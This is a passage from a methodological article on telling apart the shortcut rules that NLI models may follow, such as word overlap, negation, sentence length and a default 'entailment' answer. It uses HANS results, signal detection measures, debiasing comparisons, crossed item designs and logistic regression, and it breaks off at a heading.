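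| Two, one relevant | The farmer, who is not rich, does not own a dog. | N | E | N | E |
| Two, both relevant | It is not true that the farmer does not own a dog. | E | E | N | E |

A model that ignores negation and a model that reverses its answer for each negation would both get four of the six items right. They would make the same error on the item with two negations, only one of which is relevant. The two items with a single negation distinguish the models, because each model gets a different one wrong.

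Another way to vary negation is to add it to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes three benchmarks that earlier researchers built this way from 500 pairs each of RTE, SNLI and MNLI. These items can separate the two negation rules discussed above. A model that answers "non-entailment" because the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks should give that answer more often when only the premise is negated. A model that links negation in the hypothesis with contradiction should predict contradiction more often when the hypothesis is negated, whether or not the premise is negated too. The same researchers had found that existing NLI datasets contain few negations and that removing them often leaves the label unchanged, so ordinary test sets provide little evidence about either rule.

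Recent models still often ignore a relevant negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When the first answer was right, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated it for the negated question 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. These rates are for question answering and may not carry over to NLI. But the models changed their answers too rarely, which is the opposite of the error that a rule linking "not" with contradiction would produce.

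A negation can affect a model even when the model repeats its answer. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open-weight models sentences to complete, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores the models assigned to a right and a wrong word. The models preferred the right word in only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, but in 92% to 97% of the sentences without negation. Yet in at least 95% of the pairs, adding the negation shifted the scores towards the word that was now right. The shift was often too small to change the answer, partly because attention in the later layers favoured words associated with the negated one. The column "Ignores negation" can therefore describe a model's answers without describing its internal processing.

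### Negation in the hypothesis alone

Negation and contradiction remain strongly linked in some training data. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found "nobody is" 1,784 times in SNLI hypotheses labelled "contradiction", and never with another label. To break such links, he kept each hypothesis and had a language model edit the premise so that the correct label changed. A model that looks only at the hypothesis cannot get both versions right, because it must give them the same answer. A small network trained on SNLI got both right in 63.5% of pairs even before training on the edited examples, so it must have used the premise in those pairs. The pairs also cover cues other than negation, such as "is sleeping", so the figure does not measure reliance on negation words alone.

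Hypotheses written by language models still contain cues, but the cues can differ from those in crowdworkers' hypotheses. For *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak gave three language models the same instructions that SNLI's crowdworkers had received. Among Mistral 7B's hypotheses, 94% of those containing "not" were contradictions. In GPT-4's hypotheses, the most frequent words that indicated a contradiction included "swimming" and "pool" but no common negation word. A model trained on GPT-4's data could therefore pass a negation test and still rely on single words in the hypothesis.

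Accuracy can also depend on how the negation is expressed. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy on the same content when it is negated with a prefix rather than with "not". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) covers more than 200 negation cues and finds that training on prefixes and suffixes improves models' understanding of negation much more than training on single words such as "not". Results for "not important" may therefore not hold for "unimportant", and deleting "no" and "not" from a test set leaves other negations in place.

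### Sentence length

In SNLI, short hypotheses tend to be entailed and long ones neutral. Gururangan and colleagues found that 60% of its entailed hypotheses have at most seven words or punctuation marks, while the median for neutral ones is nine. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more are neutral. This tendency is reversed in *SEA-NLI* (2026), which tests knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, so a length rule learned from SNLI would mislead a model there.

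A relative length rule for HANS predicts "entailment" when the hypothesis is shorter than the premise. This fits the errors on subsequence and constituent items but not those on subject-object swaps, where the premise and hypothesis are equally long. An absolute length rule, which predicts "entailment" for any short hypothesis, does fit the errors on swaps, since their hypotheses have only five words.

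Neither rule explains why some of these items are harder than others. The example sentences and mean accuracies in the table come from the study of 100 BERT copies.

| Non-entailed lexical overlap items | Words in premise | Words in hypothesis | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap of subject and object | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Passive | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Conjunction | 8 | 5 | 45 |
| Prepositional phrase | 8 | 5 | 41 |
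| Relative clause | 9 | 5 | 33 |

The hypotheses are all the same length, so the absolute rule predicts equal accuracy across the five types. Under a graded version of the relative rule, accuracy should be highest for swaps and fall as the premise gets longer. Instead, the three types with the longest premises have the highest accuracy. Length could still bias predictions towards "entailment" equally in all five types. HANS has no long hypotheses for comparison, so it can't be used to rule this out.

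The test with five phrases in the premise provides better evidence against the relative rule. It adds 20 words to the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged, which makes the hypothesis much shorter relative to the premise. It also cannot lower the share of hypothesis words found in the premise. The relative rule predicts more "entailment" answers, but in the 2018 study, wrong "neutral" answers made up a larger share of errors in all six models, rising from 33% to 46% in the best one. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa lost only two or three points each, so for these three models at least, a longer premise by itself makes little difference.

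Comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, longer sentences go with lower overlap. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 95.4% on one dataset and 88.6% after another language model rewrote the metaphors in literal words. The rewriting lengthened the average sentence only from 7.3 to 8.1 words, but it raised the number of character changes needed to turn the premise into the hypothesis from 6 to 24. The loss of overlap is therefore the likelier cause of the drop, though the rewriting also changed the meaning of some sentences. The model also scored higher on a dataset averaging 16 words per sentence (90.5%) than on one averaging 7 (85.2%), so length does not predict its accuracy across datasets.

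A model can still pick up a length rule from the examples in its prompt. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), Schoch and Ji gave language models 16 solved examples. Those with one label came from the shortest items, and those with the other label came from the longest. The models then did worse on HANS and other datasets when an item's length did not match the examples for its label. For Llama 3 8B, an average difference of about three words between the labels was enough to cause this effect on HANS. On a paraphrase dataset, the effect generally began at around eight examples and grew as more were added.

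After training Llama 3 8B on examples with a length bias, Schoch and Ji could also counter the bias by putting examples with the opposite pattern in the prompt. Researchers who include solved examples when testing a model on HANS should therefore match the lengths of the entailed and non-entailed ones. Otherwise the model may learn a length rule from the prompt, and researchers could mistake the resulting errors for evidence of a rule learned from MNLI.

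## What do items that the suspected rule gets right reveal?

Rajaee and colleagues found that RoBERTa was right on 48.2% of the non-entailed HANS items, a score that could come from guessing. But it was right on 98.5% of the entailed items, where the overlap rules give the correct answer, so nearly all its errors were wrong "entailment" answers. Results on rule-consistent items can therefore rule out guessing and general confusion, but they can't show whether word overlap triggers the "entailment" answers, because a model that always answers "entailment" also gets every rule-consistent HANS item right.

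### Guessing, confusion and default answers

The table gives the accuracy (%) to expect on HANS from several kinds of model.

| Behaviour | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly between two answers | 50 | 50 |
| Guesses evenly among MNLI's three labels | 33 | 67 |
| Answers "non-entailment" to any odd sentence | near 0 | near 100 |
| Follows the overlap rule half the time, otherwise guesses between two answers | 75 | 25 |
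| Always follows the overlap rule | 100 | 0 |
| Always answers "entailment" | 100 | 0 |

RoBERTa fits none of these rows exactly, but its result is far from guessing. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports a version of BERT with a similar score on non-entailed items (43.5% on the lexical overlap group). That model was right on only 62.0% of the entailed items, so it did little better than guessing. The two models would have looked alike if they had been tested only on non-entailed items.

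The second row of the table matters for models trained on MNLI's three labels. Their chance accuracy is 50% on HANS as a whole but not on either half, so a three-label model that scores 60% on the non-entailed half does worse there than random guessing.

How researchers reduce three labels to two can also affect the result. Suppose a model gives "entailment" a probability of 40% and the other two labels 30% each. Its highest-scoring label is "entailment", although it puts 60% of the probability on non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues used the highest-scoring label. They also tried adding the scores for the other two labels, which made little difference because their models almost always gave a single label more than half the probability.

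Consistent items control well for difficulty only if they resemble the inconsistent ones. HANS uses the same vocabulary in both halves, so unfamiliar nouns and verbs should cause trouble in both, but the grammar often differs. It is easier to see that "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer" than to work out who danced in "The senator near the lawyer danced." A closer control keeps the premise and changes only the hypothesis, from "The lawyer danced" to "The senator danced." Even then, a model that answers "entailment" whenever it can't analyse a sentence would pass the control and fail the original item, just as a model following an overlap rule would.

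### Items without the cue

Separating the overlap rule from a constant answer requires HANS-style items whose hypotheses contain a word missing from the premise. For example, the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails "Someone visited the lawyer" but not "Someone visited the doctors". A model that always answers "entailment" accepts both hypotheses, while one that follows the one-way overlap rule, and otherwise uses the meaning of the sentences, accepts only the first.

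Both items are necessary. The two models both accept the first, so it can't separate them. The second isn't enough alone either, because a model might reject it only because "someone" is new. If a model accepts the first item and "The lawyer visited the doctors" but rejects the second item, a constant preference for "entailment" cannot explain its answers.

Ordinary MNLI items only partly fill this gap. The 2019 models' scores on them show that the models weren't giving the same answer to every item, but a model might still prefer "entailment" for short, artificial sentences like those in HANS. People also score differently on the two sets. McCoy and colleagues compare their crowdworkers' 76% on HANS with the 92% that workers from the same platform had scored on MNLI in an earlier study.

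The newly written items in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* keep the style of the source text more constant. All the premises come from Wikipedia, and language models wrote hypotheses in the style of MNLI and in a style that avoids its known cues. Each model wrote half the items in each style, so differences between the writers should not explain differences between the styles. A classifier that sees only the hypothesis scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style items and 41.9% on the others, and the share of contradictions with a negation word fell from 39% to zero. The 41.9% is still above the 33% expected from guessing if the labels are equally common, so some cues probably remained. The same check would also be useful in tests of overlap, because removing one cue can introduce another.

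In their automated method, Ravuru and Srivastava first take items where a cue is present but its associated label is wrong, and check whether the model gives that label more often than it does on items without the cue. A model that always answered "entailment" would do so equally often in both groups, so the overlap cue would fail the test. The two groups may still differ in other ways, so they then edit individual items.

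### The HEUR score

Bandel and colleagues combine a model's results on the two halves of a challenge set into one score, HEUR, which is its accuracy on rule-consistent items minus its accuracy on rule-inconsistent items. They interpret a high score as heavy reliance on lexical overlap. They trained models of different sizes on MNLI and tested them on the lexical overlap group of HANS after one pass through the training data and after six. Each figure below is the median of six training runs.

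| Model | Passes | MNLI (%) | Consistent (%) | Inconsistent (%) | HEUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 93.7 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 63.5 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 89.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 21.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 18.4 |
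| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 7.2 |

(The paper prints 4.2 for the last model, but its two accuracies differ by 7.2.)

Larger models and longer training both lowered the score, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Bandel and colleagues conclude that models learn the overlap rule early in training and stop using it later. They found similar but weaker trends in paraphrase identification, where the lowest score on PAWS was still 51.7.

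A low HEUR score suggests that a model relies less on overlap, but it doesn't mean that the model is good at the task. After six passes, BERT-base has a lower score than RoBERTa-base (18.5 against 21.2), yet it is right on 44% of the inconsistent items, while RoBERTa-base is right on 77%. BERT-base's score fell mainly because its accuracy on the consistent items dropped by 35 points.

On a balanced set, HEUR measures how often a model labels items "entailment", whatever the reason. Let H be the rate at which the model gives this label to entailed items, and F the rate for non-entailed items. Accuracy is H on the consistent items and 1 − F on the inconsistent ones, so HEUR is H − (1 − F), or H + F − 1. Since (H + F)/2 is the share of all items that the model labels "entailment", HEUR is twice that share minus one.

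*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses the same kind of subtraction but interprets it differently. Its bias score is accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no", and it treats a high score as a preference for "yes". The benchmark can support this reading because it includes a negated form of each question, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer. On the affirmative questions, Qwen3 0.6B was right on 99.7% of the valid inferences and 3.0% of the invalid ones, much like BERT on HANS. It mostly answered "yes" to the negated questions too, and was right on 16.0% of the valid inferences and 87.8% of the invalid ones. A model that accepted every conclusion should have answered "no" to the negated questions, so Qwen3 0.6B was biased more toward the word "yes" than toward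 accepting the conclusions.

The benchmark also reports the lower of a model's two accuracies, which is 0% for a model that always gives the same answer and 50% for one that guesses at random. Only 9 of 29 models scored above 50%. The lower accuracy is harder to improve by trading one kind of error for the other, but it still doesn't identify the cause of the errors.

### Discrimination and bias

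Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions, provides separate measures of how well someone tells two kinds of item apart and how much they prefer one answer. It assumes that each item produces internal evidence and that the person or model answers "entailment" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. In the simplest version, the evidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d′/2 for entailed items and −d′/2 for non-entailed items. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version for a memory task in which people judge whether they have seen an item before.

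If the threshold is c, the two rates are H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Let z be the inverse of Φ, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both rates and then subtracting or adding them gives:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The first measure, d′, measures discrimination and is zero when the model answers "entailment" equally often to both kinds of item. The second, c, measures bias, and a negative value means a preference for "entailment". A model that guesses evenly among three labels answers "entailment" only a third of the time, so it has a d′ of zero and a c of about 0.4. A c of zero therefore means a slight preference for "entailment" compared with random guessing.

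On HANS, c doesn't distinguish a general preference for "entailment" from an overlap rule. Every item has full overlap, so a rule that makes "entailment" more likely at full overlap lowers the threshold on all of them, just as a general preference would. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which examines when language models decide to act, also notes that the threshold reflects every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. To separate out that preference, some of its questions were reversed so that "no" means "act". The models usually leaned against acting, and 12 of the 16 tested this way still did after correcting for their preferred word. Researchers could use the same check with language models that answer NLI questions with "yes" or "no".

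Cue-absent items also make it possible to compare c across levels of overlap. For BERT on SNLI, Rajaee and colleagues' figures give a c of −1.9 at full overlap and +0.7 at no overlap, so one fixed preference for "entailment" cannot explain both values.

### What the debiased models learned

Rajaee and colleagues tested three methods meant to reduce reliance on shallow rules. The simplest was to train for 20 passes through the training data instead of three. Another used "forgettable" examples, which a simple model without word-order information either never learned or learned and later got wrong. After ordinary training on MNLI, they trained BERT further on about 66,000 of these examples.

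The third method, product of experts, trains the main model together with a weak model that is likely to pick up shallow rules. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to add up to one. If the weak model already gives the correct label a high probability, the example changes the main model little, so training concentrates on examples that the weak model gets wrong.

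For the original BERT, H is 0.985 and F is 1 − 0.293, or 0.707. Their z values are 2.17 and 0.54, so d′ is about 1.6 and c about −1.4. The table gives the same calculation for all the models, using accuracies averaged over three training runs.

| Model and training | Entailed (%) | Non-entailed (%) | HEUR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 98.5 | 29.3 | 69.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| BERT, longer training | 99.0 | 32.6 | 66.4 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
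| BERT, forgettable examples | 91.8 | 55.9 | 35.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| BERT, product of experts | 71.6 | 62.2 | 9.4 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| RoBERTa, original | 98.5 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| RoBERTa, longer training | 97.8 | 48.2 | 49.6 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| RoBERTa, forgettable examples | 88.1 | 69.7 | 18.4 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 79.3 | 71.4 | 7.9 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

Product of experts is easily the best method by HEUR. It raised accuracy on non-entailed items from the original BERT's 29% to 62%. But it reduced d′ from 1.6 to 0.9, so the model became worse at telling entailed items from non-entailed ones. The forgettable-examples method left d′ about the same. Both methods mainly shifted the threshold away from "entailment". The results for RoBERTa follow the same pattern.

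Overall accuracy can rise in this way without any gain in discrimination. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 64% to 74% after further training on forgettable examples. Under the model's assumptions, the original BERT would have reached 79% without that training if its threshold had been halfway between the two distributions, since Φ(1.63/2) is 0.79.

The models moved away from "entailment" mainly when overlap was high, however. On SNLI pairs with full overlap, the methods improved accuracy on non-entailments but lowered it somewhat on entailments, while at low overlap the models performed much as before. The methods therefore seem to have weakened the models' default to "entailment" at high overlap, as intended, without teaching them enough grammar to replace it. When Rajaee and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable examples, the benefit hardly changed,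 which suggests that BERT did not learn specifically from exceptions to the overlap rule.

Product of experts may still have improved something that HANS doesn't measure. BERT's accuracy rose from 57% to 72% on WANLI, a set of items that GPT-3 generated and crowdworkers checked. The model could have become better at inference. If most WANLI items are labeled "non-entailment", the gain could also be another effect of giving that answer more often. Accuracy by label would help distinguish these explanations.

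The same caution applies to the debiasing results of Ravuru and Srivastava. Their most successful method for BERT, a version of product of experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of cue and label, raised the model's HANS score from 52.4% to 65.0%. Suppose the original model was right on 99% of the entailed items, and therefore on about 6% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. The new overall score is consistent with d′ rising to about 1.8, if accuracy on entailed items stayed at 99%, or staying at about 0.8, if accuracy became 65% on both halves.

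Longer training can improve discrimination in some models. The formulas, applied to the medians from Bandel and colleagues, give a d′ that rises from 1.2 after one pass to 2.8 after six for RoBERTa-base, and from 0.8 to 1.4 for BERT-large. For BERT-base, d′ stays at about 0.1, although HEUR falls by 75 points. The conclusion that longer training makes models stop using the overlap rule may be right for all three, but BERT-base had learned almost nothing to use in its place.

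### How far to trust d′

These values depend on the assumption that the evidence is equally spread out for both kinds of item. If it is more spread out for non-entailed items, moving the threshold away from "entailment" lowers the calculated d′ even when the model's ability is unchanged. This could explain the whole fall from 1.6 to 0.9 with product of experts only if the evidence were almost twice as spread out for non-entailed items. That is possible, since BERT's accuracy varies greatly among the non-entailed sentence types. It is therefore safer to say that discrimination shows no sign of improving than to say that it fell by half.

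If a model handles one sentence type well and fails completely on another, a single d′ computed from its average accuracy describes neither. The measure is also unreliable when a rate is near 100%, because a small change in the rate then changes z a lot. BERT's accuracy on entailed items had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs, and changing the average by that much in either direction would give a d′ as low as 1.4 or as high as 2.2. At exactly 100%, z is infinite, so researchers need a correction, such as counting half an item as an error.

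Language models partly avoid this problem because they produce probabilities as well as answers. Researchers can vary the threshold and calculate H and F at each setting, which shows whether the equal-spread assumption holds. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) takes this approach and fits models that allow unequal spreads. It also finds that changing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, does more than move the threshold.

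Some direct evidence supports applying the distinction between discrimination and bias to language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that manipulations meant to change a model's preference for an answer mainly moved the threshold and left discrimination about the same. The threshold depended on the prompt as well as the model. When a prompt stated how common one class of text was, the threshold shifted in a trained version of Gemma 3 4B, and a different wording nearly halved that shift. A value of c for a prompted model is therefore specific to the prompt used.

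### People make balanced errors

Crowdworkers scored 75% on the entailed items in HANS and 77% on the non-entailed ones. These scores give a HEUR of −2 and a c close to zero, so the crowdworkers had no overall preference for "entailment".

The crowdworkers' d′ is about 1.4, no higher than the 1.6 of the original BERT in the table above. BERT's overall accuracy was 12 points lower than theirs, but in this simple model the difference comes entirely from its preference for "entailment". The comparison doesn't show that BERT reads as well as a person, because pooling the answers of people with different thresholds tends to lower d′, some crowdworkers may have been careless, and BERT's value is imprecise. The three linguists averaged 97%, which would give a d′ of about 3.8 if they did equally well on both kinds of item. Still, the comparison shows why low accuracy on non-entailed items doesn't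 necessarily mean that a model can't distinguish them from entailed ones.

### Known facts and common words

Pretraining gives large language models other possible rules for NLI. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied two in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. The attestation bias makes a model more likely to answer "entailment" if it has probably seen the hypothesis in its training text, whatever the premise. The relative frequency bias makes a model more likely to answer "entailment" if the hypothesis has a more common verb phrase than the premise.

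Neither bias explains the errors on HANS very well, because hypotheses such as "The lawyer danced" don't state known facts, and swapping the subject and object leaves the verb unchanged. But the study shows how items consistent with a rule can distinguish it from a constant answer. The attestation bias correctly predicts that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", because the hypothesis is a known fact. It also correctly predicts that "Apple owns Samsung" does not entail "Apple bought Samsung", because that hypothesis is not a known fact. The consistent group therefore contains both entailed and non-entailed items, as does the adversarial group, where the bias gives the wrong answer. A model that always answered "entailment" would show no ability to tell the labels apart in either group.

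McKenna and colleagues used items from the Levy/Holt dataset in which the entailment holds in one direction only. They asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown, to find out whether the model treated it as known. The table gives each model's score on consistent items, then on adversarial ones, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The scores summarise performance over all possible thresholds, so a simple preference for one answer does not affect them. In the masked versions, labels such as "location X" replace the names.

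| Model | Attestation, original | Attestation, masked | Frequency, original | Frequency, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 / 8.1 | 52.1 / 34.4 | 42.1 / 32.3 | 55.3 / 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 / 10.8 | 67.1 / 18.8 | 53.5 / 43.2 | 50.4 / 35.0 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 / 31.5 | 58.1 / 46.6 | 63.3 / 53.0 | 59.9 / 47.3 |

Masking the names reduced the difference for attestation and increased it for frequency. This suggests that the models used names to recall facts and relied more on word frequency when they couldn't recall them. The attestation effect also depends on the dataset. On RTE-1, an older NLI set, PaLM's scores on the two groups differed by only 3.7 points.

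The two groups could differ in difficulty, so McKenna and colleagues added a control. They replaced each premise's verb phrase with a random one but kept the hypothesis, producing pairs such as the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas." Almost any "entailment" answer is then an error, though a manual check found that about 10% of the new pairs were entailments by accident. The three models made this error about twice as often when they labeled the hypothesis true. Because this compares non-entailed items with and without the cue, a constant preference for "entailment" cannot explain the difference.

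In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) scored this comparison by subtracting the rate of "entailment" answers for other hypotheses from the rate for known ones. On random-premise items, Llama 3 8B scored 23 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 14, and training it on inferences about invented facts reduced it to 6. One training example infers that Steve Jobs died in London from the false premise that he was assassinated there. The researchers compared the models at an accuracy of 50%. If that is accuracy on the random-premise items, every model answered "entailment" to half of them, so the lower scores cannot be explained by models giving that answer less often overall.

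The same kind of training had a different effect on the frequency bias. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that it widened the gap between scores on consistent and adversarial items in all four models they tested. For Llama 3 8B, the score on consistent items rose from 74.0 to 85.2, while the score on adversarial items went from 61.7 to 62.5. They conclude that training increased reliance on frequency. But greater reliance alone would lower the adversarial score, and it didn't fall. The model may have improved at inference and also come to rely more on frequency, so that the two effects cancelled out on the adversarial items.

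Frequency is also harder to remove as a cue than overlap, because it is related to meaning. General verbs tend to be more common than specific ones, and entailment often runs from the specific to the general, as when "whisper" entails "talk". So a good model's correct answers will often agree with the frequency rule even if the model never uses frequency.

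## How does a crossed set of items separate the rules?

HANS has no items that separate an overlap rule from a general preference for "entailment". A crossed design avoids this problem by including every combination of the suspected cues and the correct label, so each rule predicts a different pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Building the set

The designers start by listing the rival rules, each with a fallback answer for items that lack its cue. They then turn each cue into a factor, a property they can set to different values, such as full or partial overlap. They cross the factors with the correct label, so that every combination of cues occurs equally often in entailed and non-entailed items. No cue then predicts the label or another cue. Finally, they match the items on whatever else might affect the answer, such as vocabulary, plausibility and length.

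Suppose we are comparing four rules. The first always predicts "entailment", and the second is the two-way overlap rule. The third, a noun-order rule, predicts "entailment" when the two people appear in the same order in both sentences and "non-entailment" otherwise. The fourth predicts "non-entailment" when the premise contains an extra negation.

Four premises and four hypotheses are enough to cross overlap, noun order, negation and label. The table gives the correct answer for each of the 16 pairs, with E for entailment and N for non-entailment.

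| Premise | The doctor phoned the lawyer. | The lawyer phoned the doctor. | The doctor contacted the lawyer. | The lawyer contacted the doctor. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor, who was very late, phoned the lawyer. | E | N | E | N |
| The doctor, who was not late, phoned the lawyer. | E | N | E | N |
| The doctor, who was very late, was phoned by the lawyer. | N | E | N | E |
| The doctor, who was not late, was phoned by the lawyer. | N | E | N | E |

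The overlap rule predicts E in the two "phoned" columns and N in the two "contacted" columns. The noun-order rule predicts E wherever the hypothesis starts with the doctor. The negation rule predicts N in the two rows with "not" and E in the others. Each of the four rules gets eight of the 16 items right, so overall accuracy can't distinguish them, but any two disagree on eight items.

A model might also follow a one-way overlap rule, answering "entailment" at full overlap and answering correctly otherwise. It would fail only the four non-entailed items in the "phoned" columns.

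Every premise occurs with every hypothesis, so neither sentence predicts the label by itself. "Very" and "not" keep the premises the same length, except that passive premises are two words longer than active ones. Half the items of each kind are entailed, so length doesn't predict the label. The clause about being late removes another cue by ensuring that no hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of its premise.

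The label here depends on noun order and voice (active or passive) together, so a model has to use both to predict it. A full version would need many other nouns and verbs. It would also need a copy of each item with the two people exchanged, because the doctor always comes first in these premises, and a check that the model accepts "contacted" as following from "phoned" when nothing else changes.

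### Combinations that cannot exist

Nested cues can't be crossed. For example, there are no items with the subsequence cue but without full overlap.

Designers can instead arrange the cues as steps, each adding one cue to those before it, and include both labels at every step.

| Step | Entailed | Not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| One new word | The senator and the lawyer often danced. → The lawyer moved. | The senator near the lawyer often danced. → The lawyer moved. |
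| Full overlap, but not an unbroken stretch | The senator and the lawyer often danced. → The lawyer danced. | The senator near the lawyer often danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Unbroken stretch, but not a constituent | The senator and the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | The senator knew that the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. | The senator said that the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |

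Comparing neighbouring rows shows what each cue adds. If "entailment" answers become more common from the first row to the second, full overlap matters. A further rise in the third row comes from the unbroken stretch, since only "often" has been removed. The last step is the hardest to interpret because the grammar of the premise changes too. In the first three rows, "and" always goes with entailment and "near" with non-entailment, so a real test would need several constructions for each label.

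### Siegler's balance-scale problems

Siegler's balance-scale test of 1976 works on this principle. Schapiro and McClelland (2009), in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*, describe his four suspected rules:

- Rule I compares only the number of weights on each side.
- Rule II also compares their distance from the centre, but only when the numbers are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, and guesses or muddles through when they conflict.
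- Rule IV multiplies weight by distance on each side and compares the products, which is correct.

Siegler used six types of problem. In balance problems, the two sides are identical. In weight problems, only the number of weights differs, and in distance problems, only the distance. In conflict problems, one side has more weights and the other has its weights farther out. The side with more weights goes down in conflict-weight problems, the other side goes down in conflict-distance problems, and the scale stays level in conflict-balance problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers each rule predicts, as set out by Schmidt and Ling. The 33s come from guessing among left, right and level.

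| Problem type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Weight | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict-weight | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-distance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict-balance | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |

With equal numbers of each problem type, Rules II and III both give an average of 67% correct, but their patterns across the types are very different. A child who moves from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at conflict-weight problems, which is hard to explain as a general change in ability. The balance and weight problems don't separate the rules, but they show whether a child understands the task.

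McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, describe how Siegler scored the answers. Each child judged 24 problems, four of each type, without seeing the results. Siegler counted a child as using a rule if fewer than four answers differed from the rule's predictions. About 90% of the children fitted one of the four rules. Someone who guessed at random would match Rule I this closely about six times in 100 million.

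The criterion separates neighbouring rules less well. Rules I and II disagree only on the four distance problems. A child who followed Rule I on two of them and Rule II on the other two would be within the limit for both.

### A regression on the cues

Logistic regression can estimate the effect of each cue from a model's answers. Let P be the probability that the model answers "entailment" on an item, so that P/(1 − P) is the odds of this answer. For the set of items about the doctor and the lawyer, the equation is:

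ln(P/(1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁·label + b₂·overlap + b₃·order + b₄·negation

Each factor takes the value +½ or −½. The value is +½ for an entailed item, full overlap, the same noun order in both sentences, and a premise with "not". Each coefficient from b₁ to b₄ is then the change in the log-odds when its factor changes from −½ to +½ and the others stay the same.

| Coefficient | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | General preference for "entailment" when positive, or for "non-entailment" when negative |
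| b₁ | Ability to tell entailed items from non-entailed ones, apart from the cues |
| b₂ | Effect of full overlap, positive under the overlap rule |
| b₃ | Effect of keeping the noun order, positive under the noun-order rule |
| b₄ | Effect of an extra negation in the premise, negative under the negation rule |

The coefficients b₀ and b₁ correspond to bias and discrimination in signal detection theory, but b₀ no longer includes the effects of the cues. On HANS, the overlap factor would be +½ for every item, so the regression could estimate only the sum b₀ + ½b₂, however many items it used.

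This equation assumes that overlap changes the log-odds equally for entailed and non-entailed items. But under a one-way overlap rule, the correct label should matter less when overlap is full. Adding the term b₅·label·overlap can capture this.

Suppose that noun order and negation have no effect, and that a model answers "entailment" at the following rates.

| Overlap | Entailed items | Non-entailed items |
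|---|---|---|
| Full | 95% | 70% |
| Partial | 80% | 10% |

These rates give b₀ ≈ 0.7, b₁ ≈ 2.8, b₂ ≈ 2.3 and b₅ ≈ −1.5. The b₂ estimate means that full overlap multiplies the odds of "entailment" by about 10, averaged over the two labels on the log scale. The positive b₁ means that the model also distinguishes the labels. The negative b₅ means that the model distinguishes them less well at full overlap, where the log-odds for entailed and non-entailed items differ by 2.1 instead of 3.6. Accuracy alone would have shown only that the model was right on about 74% of the items.

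If a model gives the same answer to every item with a certain cue, the estimated coefficient can grow without limit. Researchers then need a version of the method that penalises very large coefficients.

### Comparing two rules directly

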